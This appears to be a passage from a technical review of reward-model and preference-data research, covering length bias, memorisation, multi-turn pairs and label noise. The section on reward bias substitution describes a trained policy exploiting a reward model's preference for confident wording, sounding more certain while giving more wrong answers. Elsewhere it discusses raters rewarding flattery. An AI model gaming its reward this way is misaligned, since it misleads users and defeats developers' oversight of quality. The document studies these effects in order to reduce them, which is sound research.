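The researchers call each choice among four responses a comparison. Each comparison yields three preference pairs, because the chosen response is preferred to each of the other three, whose order is unknown. The dataset therefore has about 700,000 pairs, although pairs from the same comparison share a chosen response.

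Using a single model removes differences between chatbots from the start. Unlike PRISM, however, the design does not clearly narrow the choice in later exchanges, where a fourth varied answer replaces the default one. Only the default came with an instruction to keep responses short, so some choices in the opening exchange may reflect a preference for length.

### Should the author of a prompt judge the answers?

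In both datasets, people mostly judged answers to their own messages, partly because it is impractical to pause a live conversation while someone else picks each reply. OpenAssistant avoided this problem by letting volunteers add to a conversation at different times.

Someone who asks for a "simple" recipe knows whether they meant few ingredients or few steps, but they may also rate flattering replies highly. If a user writes that vaccines are unnecessary for healthy children and asks for help with a letter to the school, that user may prefer the reply that just writes the letter, while an outside annotator may prefer the one that questions the claim.

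PRISM could be especially vulnerable to this, because it asked for conversations about values and controversies and gave no rules about what makes a good answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests, for example when they want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can be harmful. Outsiders' judgments have limits too. Zhang and colleagues say that the people in their survey judged answers to prompts they had not written, and might have used different criteria for their own prompts.

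Graduate students rejudged Chatbot Arena battles, which let the researchers compare the judgments of people who wrote the prompts with those of outsiders, but the researchers did not measure flattery. Community Alignment would allow a different test, because at least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts and the annotators also wrote prompts of their own. The two sets of prompts cover different subjects, though, so a fair test would need the prompt's writer and other people to judge the same replies.

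A developer could also separate the two tasks. The author could pick a reply to continue the conversation, and other people could label the stored pairs afterwards. This would cost more but would show where the author's choice was unusual.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used both datasets to find out which pairs a reward model learns only by having seen them. They trained a small reward model, with one billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Every pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five, and the researchers split the data by user. For each pair, they calculated

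memorisation = average probability of the correct label when trained on the pair − average probability when not trained on it

If a reward model gives the chosen response a 95% chance of winning after training on the pair and 60% otherwise, memorisation is 0.35. The researchers then measured 84 features of each response, such as its complexity and politeness, and trained another small network to predict the results from these features and the datasets' metadata. They used this network to estimate how much each feature contributed.

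In PRISM, the strongest influence was which chatbot had written the responses. The reward models learned to favour certain chatbots' styles. When the user had preferred a usually less popular chatbot's answer, the reward models had to memorise the pair in training, and they did badly on unseen pairs of this kind. When both responses came from the same chatbot, the reward models fitted even their training data much less well.

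That last result is relevant to the value of later exchanges because those are where PRISM's single-chatbot pairs come from. It supports the idea that these pairs are harder to learn once the chatbot's identity no longer helps. But they also have longer contexts and more similar scores, so PRISM alone cannot separate these causes. Comparing earlier and later exchanges would be easier in Community Alignment, where one model wrote the responses at every exchange. In Anthropic's data, accuracy fell slightly after the first exchange and then hardly changed, which suggests that a growing context is not the main difficulty.

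In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them were recruited in a second round meant to reach groups that the first had missed. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or topics, and concluded that the models had memorised something specific to how the group was recruited. Splitting the pairs at random would have put the same people in both training and test data and hidden some of this weakness.

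In both datasets, the reward models fitted their training pairs best when users had a strong preference. On unseen pairs, preference strength had little effect in PRISM except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misuse of memory, because a good reward model should get obvious cases right without training on them and memorise only difficult ones.

The evidence for this is weaker in PRISM than in Community Alignment. For PRISM, the researchers built the difference between a user's scores for two responses into the training loss, which by itself pushes the reward model to separate pairs with larger differences more widely. The result for held-out pairs also seems to conflict with Meta's Llama 2 data, where accuracy on such pairs rose steeply with preference strength. One reason may be that Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the effect of preference strength separately from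 the effects of other features. If users strongly prefer answers from certain chatbots, some of the effect will be attributed to the chatbot's identity instead.

The reward models also continued to use length as a shortcut. Kirk and colleagues had instructed PRISM's chatbots to use at most 50 words to keep length from influencing preferences. The reward models still tended to favour the longer or more complex response in unseen pairs, and had to memorise cases in which the user chose the simpler one. In some of the most heavily memorised pairs, the chosen response was only one word long.

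The results on flattery are mildly reassuring. The reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs in which only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, so they had evidently not learned a general preference for such responses that carried over readily to new users. The results do not show how often authors reward flattery.

A model with three billion parameters gave similar results, but both models are small by current standards. The study measures associations, so it does not prove that any one feature caused the memorisation.

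### Pairs that differ over several exchanges

The two conversations in an ordinary preference pair usually differ only in the final response, whether raters judge every exchange or only the last. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *MUSIC* that such pairs teach a reward model too little about the quality of a whole conversation, including whether the assistant stays consistent.

The loss function supports part of this objection. The two responses in an ordinary pair share the same history, so any part of the score that depends only on the history cancels, and training does not correct errors in it. That part may decide the result when the reward model compares two conversations with different histories.

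Comparisons between replies that share a conversation history can still teach some consistency. If the assistant has told the user to water the basil once a week, and one of two candidate replies says to water it daily without explanation, a judge can reject that reply for contradicting the earlier advice. A shared history is enough for choosing the next reply, but not for comparing two complete conversations.

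Li and colleagues created pairs of the missing kind without human judges:

1. They take an existing conversation of at most five exchanges and keep a random number of exchanges from its beginning.
2. They make two copies. In each, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user and writes the next message.
3. In the copy that will be labelled as preferred, Gemini also plays the assistant and answers normally.
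4. In the other copy, Gemini first changes the user's request into a related but different one, then answers the changed request well.
5. The changed request is deleted, which leaves the original message followed by an answer that misses the point.
6. They repeat this for up to five exchanges.

For example, the user may ask how often to water basil but get good advice on how often to fertilise it. The two conversations become less alike as the simulated user responds to different answers.

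The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset that consists mostly of single exchanges and pairs that differ only at the end. Starting from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, they trained one reward model on the combined data and another on Skywork alone. Each model then chose among two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three exchanges. Gemini judged the complete conversations and preferred those chosen by the model trained on the combined data. That model's advantage generally grew with the number of candidates.

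Accuracy on RewardBench, which mainly tests single exchanges, also rose:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7% | 91.9% | 83.8% | 88.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork and the added pairs | 87.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 89.7% | 82.5% |

The largest gain was in reasoning, which has little to do with long conversations. This suggests that the new pairs taught the reward model a more general skill, perhaps checking whether an answer addresses the question. Every answer in the worse conversation misses its question, including the last, so a reward model could often identify the worse conversation from the final exchange alone. The answers do not have to contradict each other, so the pairs do not teach consistency very directly.

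At each exchange in the conversation test, the reward model compared replies to the same history, so the test also did not require the ability that ordinary pairs fail to teach. Gemini played the user in both training and testing, wrote the training answers and judged the result, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's own preferences. The results show that the added data helped, but they do not show that differences over several exchanges were the reason. A stronger experiment would use human judges and compare these pairs with the same number of single-exchange pairs made in the same way.

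### Judging each exchange and the whole conversation

For *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), human annotators judged each exchange in a conversation on four qualities, including how well it fitted the context, and the whole conversation on five, including whether the assistant had completed the task. Models equipped with image tools generated both sides of the conversations. The release has 32,459 human preference annotations. The dataset is multimodal, with an average of 5.3 images per conversation, so its results may not carry over fully to text.

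A judgement of a whole conversation covers qualities that no single reply has, but it gives less guidance about what to change. If a person prefers one four-exchange conversation to another, a single label covers eight replies, four in each conversation. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on judgements of individual exchanges captured human preferences better than those trained on judgements of whole conversations. Models trained on either type of judgement could partly predict the other, though predicting judgements of individual exchanges from those of whole conversations was easier than the reverse. The researchers suggest that judgements of whole conversations reflect a person's more stable preferences.

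They also trained models on only the first few exchanges and tested them on later ones. Accuracy improved as the training data covered more of the conversation, but the benefit was smaller for exchanges further beyond those used in training. This is the most direct evidence here that judgements at later exchanges add training signal that the opening does not. But some of the improvement might come from having more training data, since including more exchanges can also increase the amount of data.

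When general-purpose AI models compared two responses or two conversations, they agreed with the human judges only 50% to 55% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were better at individual exchanges than at whole conversations. That was true when the judges gave scores, but in direct comparisons they did better on whole conversations in five of the ten setups.

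### Reward models in long conversations

*LongRM* (2025) tested reward models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell significantly as length increased. At the longest setting, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct got none of the reasoning comparisons right. But these tests used documents and artificial reasoning tasks, and contexts in chat preference data are usually far shorter, so the results provide little evidence about the difference between a conversation's second exchange and its fifth.

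*TurnWise* (2026) better isolates the effect of conversation, though it tests chat models, not reward models. It compares a model's response at the end of a conversation with the same model's response to an equivalent single prompt, so if the conversational response is usually worse, task difficulty cannot be the reason. The tests showed that skill in conversation is distinct from skill with single prompts. Reward models could be tested similarly, by checking whether they rank the same two replies correctly after a full conversation and after one message with the same information.

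In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on much longer interactions, using counselling that ran over six sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. They took 118 cases from textbooks, professional sources and a synthetic dataset. At various points in each case, they paired the original counsellor's reply with one that a language model had written to contain a subtle flaw, such as judging the client or weakening their hope. Three practising therapists checked 200 pairs and preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

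The benchmark also has a harder test in which the original reply must beat four flawed ones. The last column below shows the result to expect if a model's pairwise accuracy applied independently to each of the four comparisons:

| Model | One flawed reply | Four flawed replies | Expected with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 67.0% | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 78.0% | 73.4% | 36.9% |
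| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 60.9% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 65.1% | 40.0% | 18.0% |

The drop from the first column to the second is not evidence of a special problem with long conversations, although Zhou and colleagues see it as a sign that reward models struggle to stay consistent. Any judge finds it harder to rank the right response above four rivals than above one, and all 16 models in the study did better than they would have with independent errors.

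The results by session are more relevant. Accuracy with four flawed replies was generally lower in the middle and later sessions, but the best reward model's average over both tests rose from 75.8% in early sessions to 81.2% in late ones. Its performance evidently did not decline as the client's history grew. However, the models received that history as summaries followed by only the most recent messages, so they never had to process six full sessions. The subject also changed from setting goals at the start to preventing relapse near the end, and some of these tasks may be easier to judge.

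## 2024 to 2026: attempts to remove length bias and their side effects

Researchers have tried to remove length bias by changing the training pairs, the loss or the structure of the reward model, or by correcting the reward model after training. Singhal and colleagues first tried discarding pairs until the difference in length no longer predicted which response was preferred. This worked on StackExchange but left the WebGPT reward model close to chance. Most later methods also weaken the link between length and score, but many make the reward model worse at something else, sometimes without changing its overall accuracy.

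### Changing the pairs or the loss

A simpler way to balance pairs ignores the size of the length gap and considers only which response is longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, used it for small reward models that each judged a single quality. If f₁ is the share of pairs whose chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and f₂ is the share of all other pairs, the first kind makes up this share of the new sample:

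share = e^(f₁/τ) / (e^(f₁/τ) + e^(f₂/τ))

When f₁ is 60%, a τ of 1 lowers the share to 55%, and larger values bring it closer to 50%. A τ of 0.1 raises it to 88%, so a badly chosen value makes the imbalance worse. Even an equal split may not remove the length bias. If the chosen response is 200 tokens longer in half of the pairs and 20 tokens shorter in the other half, chosen responses are still 90 tokens longer on average, and early training pushes up the scores of longer responses.

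Zhang and colleagues also put length into the loss. With g again for the length gap (chosen minus rejected) and ρ for a fixed penalty per token, it becomes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − ρ × g)

The method subtracts ρ × g again when the trained model compares two responses. This term works like Meta's margin, except that it depends on length instead of preference strength. If the chosen response is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one and ρ is 0.01, its score has to exceed the rejected response's by an additional 0.6 to reach the same loss.

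The two steps can cancel out. A flexible network with enough training will learn to add ρ points per token, and subtracting the same amount afterwards restores the ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. The penalty changes the final scores only if the network does not fully learn this offset. Adding ρ × g in the loss and leaving it out afterwards would avoid the problem, because the fixed term would account for some of the preference for length, leaving less for the network to learn.

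Another option is to create pairs that separate length from content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) adds some pairs with similar content and different lengths, and others with different content and similar lengths. In the second kind, length affects both scores almost equally, so the reward model can lower the loss only by using differences in content. The resulting reward model had less length bias, and the policy trained with it wrote more concise answers.

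### Splitting the score in two

A reward model usually ends in one linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN, a method from 2024, uses two such layers, one for quality and one for length, and ignores the length score when training the policy. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, also use two layers and separate them with an additional loss:

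separation loss = |corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

Minimising it pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards 1. Their method, ALBM, then adds the length score back with a weight that depends on the prompt:

score = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

A third layer learns the weight. In principle, it could give a large weight to a request for an explanation and a small one to a simple factual question.

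Bu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on WebGPT, all starting from Vicuna-7B. The last column gives the average answer length of a policy trained with each one, probably in tokens, the unit that the paper uses for length elsewhere:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when the longer answer won | Errors when the shorter answer won | Policy's answer length |
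|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Trained on balanced pairs | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN removed most of the correlation with length, but they more than doubled the errors on pairs that the longer answer had won. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and argue that the two methods suppress length even on questions that call for detail. But they grouped the pairs by which answer won, not by whether the question called for detail, so the group also includes pairs that the longer answer won for other reasons. Any method that stops a reward model from favouring length will cause some errors in this group and correct some among pairs that the shorter answer won.

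The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm. The ordinary model's error rates imply that the longer answer was preferred in about 59% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have been about as accurate as either corrected model. The size of the drop also depends on the data. When Bu and colleagues tested the same models on part of HH-RLHF, balancing and ODIN lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points, while on StackExchange they lowered it by more than six.

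GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The balanced policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and ALBM's won 37% and lost 28%. The balanced policy's answers were less than half as long as the ordinary policy's, so GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers may explain part of its poor result. ALBM's gain in accuracy did not occur with other starting models. It was 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model with Llama-3-8B and 0.3 points less with Vicuna-13B.

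### Correcting a finished reward model

The simplest correction needs no retraining. It subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length:

corrected score = r(x, y) − α × length(y)

Some corrections assume that length bias is linear. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) doesn't. It estimates the average score at each length from answers of similar length, then subtracts that average from each answer's score. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small additional model to learn how the bias varies with length.

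In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared the first two corrections with one that changes the reward model's internal activity. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with length or with one of four other features, such as bold text and exclamation marks. They then held these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at their median activity whenever the model scored an answer.

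The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3, on RM-Bench, where length and formatting favour the correct response in easy pairs and the incorrect one in hard pairs:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty (0.001 per character) | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting a fitted curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
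| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted curve reversed the bias. FsfairX had been 39 points more accurate on easy pairs than on hard ones, and afterwards it was 20 points less accurate on the easy pairs. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, so the average did not show the change.

Fixing neurons avoided this trade-off on RM-Bench mostly because it changed very little. It had a larger effect when Shinoda and colleagues used a smaller reward model, GRM, to label pairs for DPO training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The fixed penalty raised the length-controlled win rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the ordinary win rate to 40.2%.

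Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the network's internal representation. They used school maths problems, for which a language model wrote an incorrect answer, a concise correct one and a verbose version of the correct one. Subtracting the average representation of the concise correct answers from that of the verbose ones gives a direction p, scaled to a length of 1. For a new answer with representation h, the final layer then scores

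h_new = h − (p · h) p

This removes only the component of h along p. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same answers can be used to test for bias, because a reward model should choose a correct answer over an incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose. OpenAssistant's older reward model did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias, choosing correct answers less often when those answers were verbose. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can over-correct.

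Some of the penalty might be justified, since the verbose answers averaged 477 words for a school maths problem and the rewriting could have made them worse in other ways. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27.

### When one bias replaces another

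Suppressing one bias in a reward model can lead the policy to exploit another, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. It can happen when several superficial features correlate with preference and with each other. For example, suppose a reward model gives higher scores to both long answers and confident wording, and a developer adds a length penalty. The policy can then earn a higher reward by deleting a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but", because the answer becomes shorter and sounds more confident.

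They distinguish substitution from over-correction, in which quality falls without the policy moving to another superficial feature. They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish success, substitution and over-correction, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The proof describes several starting policies that share a reward model, correction and test answers but have different outcomes after training. The test cannot detect the difference because each trained policy writes answers that differ from those in the test.

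To demonstrate substitution, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ × tokens / 100

They trained four policies at each of three values of λ:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
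| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. There is weaker evidence that the policy exploited confidence instead of length. At the strongest penalty, stated confidence rose by 4 points while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from extra wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not test directly whether the reward model had favoured more confident answers, although Fein and colleagues had found that reward models penalise correct answers that express uncertainty. The result also comes from only one combination of policy, reward model and prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

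A second experiment shows that a correction can weaken the link between score and length across prompts without weakening it among answers to the same prompt, which are what a reward model compares in use. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and applied the fitted-curve correction to five reward models. When all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and on maths problems from 0.08 to 0.10.

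The two measures can disagree because different questions need answers of different lengths. If essay questions get long answers with high scores and arithmetic questions get short answers with low scores, scores will correlate with length even if the reward model ignores length when it compares two essays. Subtracting the overall trend would then penalise the longer essay for no reason. The correlation within prompts is more relevant because best-of-N and RLHF compare answers to the same prompt.

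Removing a direction from the representation did better, reducing the correlation within prompts to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and 0.01 on maths. It raised length-controlled win rates for four of the five reward models and lowered them for the fifth. This comparison needs independent confirmation because Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers and tested the rival method at only one standard strength. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough information to rule out substitution.

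### What the data contains and what training adds

A biased reward model may reproduce a preference in its training labels or exaggerate a weak pattern in them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by studying length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data.

Among 2,500 of the training pairs, the response with list formatting was preferred 65.5% of the time when only one response used it. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. GPT-4o then rewrote answers to 100 questions per feature, first to add the feature and then to remove it. Both versions in each pair had therefore been rewritten and differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each pair.

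Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. People chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models' rate is far above the 65.5% in the training data, but this does not show that training exaggerated the preference, because training pairs differ in many ways at once, whereas in the rewritten pairs even a small advantage for lists can decide nearly every comparison.

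The gap between data and model is clearer for length. Length had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as with people's choices in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly preferred the shorter version. The labels alone therefore do not explain why the reward models favoured longer answers. The reward models may have learned to reward other features that often accompany length, or they may have inherited the bias from the language models they started from. The study does not separate these explanations.

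Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct each bias by fine-tuning the reward models on new pairs. They made these by taking existing pairs without the feature behind that bias and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. The preference for longer versions fell by 15 points to about 45%, still above the human figure.

Disagreement with the human majority fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by only 3 points for length and rose by about 4 or 5 for lists and flattery, but these smaller changes could be due to chance. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these features probably over-corrected. RewardBench scores hardly changed in any of these cases, so the benchmark did not detect the improvements or the possible harm.

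### Arena votes for the shorter answer

Rewritten answers can be artificial, but Chatbot Arena has real votes for answers that were shorter and no more heavily formatted than the losing answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*BiasReducer*, 2026) built a test set called Arena-StyleConflict from the platform's released votes for April to July 2025. They kept English conversations with one exchange, no code and a clear winner, then selected 1,000 pairs in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting.

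Liu and colleagues also edited the final layer of each reward model. With w for the layer's weights and C for the direction in which the representation changes as a feature such as length increases, the edit is

w_new = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

They chose the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a fixed amount. For each dataset, the method then uses the responses and reward scores, but not the votes, to select which features to correct.

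| Reward model | Accuracy before editing | Accuracy after editing |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% |

Four of the five original models did far worse than chance. Liu and colleagues tried two alternatives, and the better one, fine-tuning the models on additional pairs, raised the average only to 37.6%.

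Some of these errors are probably mistakes by voters. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs with such a difference in style, and users vote for the worse answer 20% of the time. The shorter answer then wins 38% of pairs, and more than a third of those votes are mistakes. A perfect judge of quality would agree with only 63% of the labels in a test set built from the pairs that the shorter answer won.

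The test set also has no matching pairs in which the longer answer won. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so a higher score could reflect either less bias or a new bias against length. RM-Bench's easy pairs guard against this, but Liu and colleagues reported results only for its hard pairs.

The experiments with policies are more reassuring. Qwen3-4B lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words when trained with the original RM-Mistral-7B, but only to 285 when trained with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the edited reward model produced shorter, less flattering answers of about the same quality. Severe over-correction would probably have lowered these ratings, although the test did not measure confidence or factual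 accuracy separately.

### What dataset makers can fix

Dataset makers choose which responses people compare, so they can pair responses of similar length to give length little effect on the loss. They can also have people judge rewritten pairs that differ mainly in length to find out how much they value the extra text, which ordinary votes do not show. To expose over-correction, dataset makers can publish test sets with equal numbers of pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which the shorter answer won.

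Dataset builders cannot balance every feature at once. If half of response pairs match on any given feature, and the features are independent, only about 3% of pairs match on all five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. Keeping only those pairs would leave little data, and the responses would still differ in other features.

How strongly a reward model relies on the remaining differences depends on its training. Their effect on answers appears only when a policy starts to exploit the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning, using at least two different starting policies. Developers should measure the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers as well as their correctness. Dataset makers could run the same test on a reward model trained on their data, but a good result might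 not hold for another reward model or policy.

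## 2024 to 2026: which dataset properties predict a better reward model

Releases of preference data usually give the number of pairs, and some also give the average number of exchanges and the average response length. A developer choosing a dataset wants to know whether these figures predict the quality of the reward model. Since 2024, researchers have trained the same reward model on many datasets and, in some experiments, changed one property at a time.

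### More pairs

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets: HH-RLHF, 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the responses. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset. They left out examples of more than 512 tokens, so long conversations are under-represented.

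More training data improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, though larger reward models gained less from each doubling. SafeRLHF had the largest gains, averaging 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of its pairs, whereas those trained on SafeRLHF needed at least half. Many of HH-RLHF's pairs therefore add little accuracy once a model has trained on the others.

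Outside the training distribution, more data often made no difference and sometimes made the reward model worse. On RewardBench, the subject of the data mattered more than its quantity. UltraFeedback gave the best results for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety, whatever the sample size. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

RewardBench is an imperfect test of this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores produced worse policies. Shen and colleagues' reward models were well below that level, so this result may not apply to them, but the researchers did not train any policies to check.

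### Wrong labels

Shen and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. Accuracy hardly changed until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. The table gives the share of its peak accuracy that each reward model kept with 30% flipped:

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
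| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages look better than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70% and it keeps 95% of that, its accuracy falls to 66.5%, and it loses 3.5 of its 20 points above chance. If it keeps only 78.9%, as Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, its accuracy falls to about 55%, and it loses roughly three quarters of those 20 points.

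The Bradley-Terry model explains why random flips do less damage than one might expect. If judges prefer A to B with probability P and a share p of the labels is then flipped, the data will show A winning with probability

P_flipped = 0.5 + (1 − 2p) × (P − 0.5)

In the basil pair, a score difference of 0.8 gave A a 69% chance of winning. With 30% of labels flipped, that falls to 57.6%, which corresponds to a score difference of only 0.3. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and that is still A until half of the labels are wrong. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities also moved towards 0.5.

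Flipping labels still weakens the pattern, which makes it harder to detect. With 30% of labels flipped, it takes about six times as many pairs to establish a small preference with the same certainty. A dataset with many redundant pairs can tolerate this better than one with few.

The smaller score differences also matter when a developer uses the reward model to train a policy. In the earlier example, the KL penalty subtracted 0.5 points from an answer's score. A gain of 0.8 outweighs that penalty, but a gain of 0.3 does not. The developer could weaken the penalty to compensate, but testing accuracy alone would not show that this was needed.

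Label noise even reduced calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model predicts and how often it is right. With 30% of labels flipped, the error for UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the original reward model had been overconfident on RewardBench. This is no reason to add noise, since a model that always predicted 50% would have no calibration error.

Predictions collapsed towards 0.5 sooner with HH-RLHF and the Arena votes than with the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with, which fits the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers.

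Random errors are also less harmful than systematic ones. If 30% of labels are wrong because judges keep choosing the longer answer when the shorter one is better, the errors do not average out, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. A dataset's tolerance for random flips is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate a bias its judges share.

### Similar responses

Shen and colleagues tested whether reward models learn little from pairs of responses that hardly differ. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the two lists in each pair were. HH-RLHF, whose responses came from closely related models, had far more similar pairs than UltraFeedback. The researchers then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size.

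The selected pairs often improved the model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. One reason may be that the network that measured similarity was tiny, with at most 33 million parameters. "Water the basil daily" and "Water the basil weekly" are nearly identical by such a measure, but following the wrong instruction could kill the plant. Larger reward models can probably learn from distinctions that the measure misses.

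### Different averages, similar results

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. Their test sets included Nectar, another dataset in which GPT-4 judged the responses. The table gives the accuracy of reward models based on Gemma-2B, in percent:

| Training data | WebGPT | Summaries | Nectar | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena |
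|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (115,000 pairs) | 59.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 67.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (22,000) | 59.1 | 58.7 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 74.1 |
| UltraFeedback (340,000) | 62.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 77.7 | 58.0 | 74.4 |

In LMSYS's table, HH-RLHF's responses are on average less than half as long as those in the first Arena release, and its conversations have almost twice as many exchanges. HH-RLHF also has five times as many pairs. Reward models trained on the two datasets were still about equally accurate on the first four test sets, which neither model had trained on, averaging 61.9% for HH-RLHF and 63.0% for Arena. These differences may still matter, since their effects could have cancelled out, but the dataset averages would have been poor predictors of the result.

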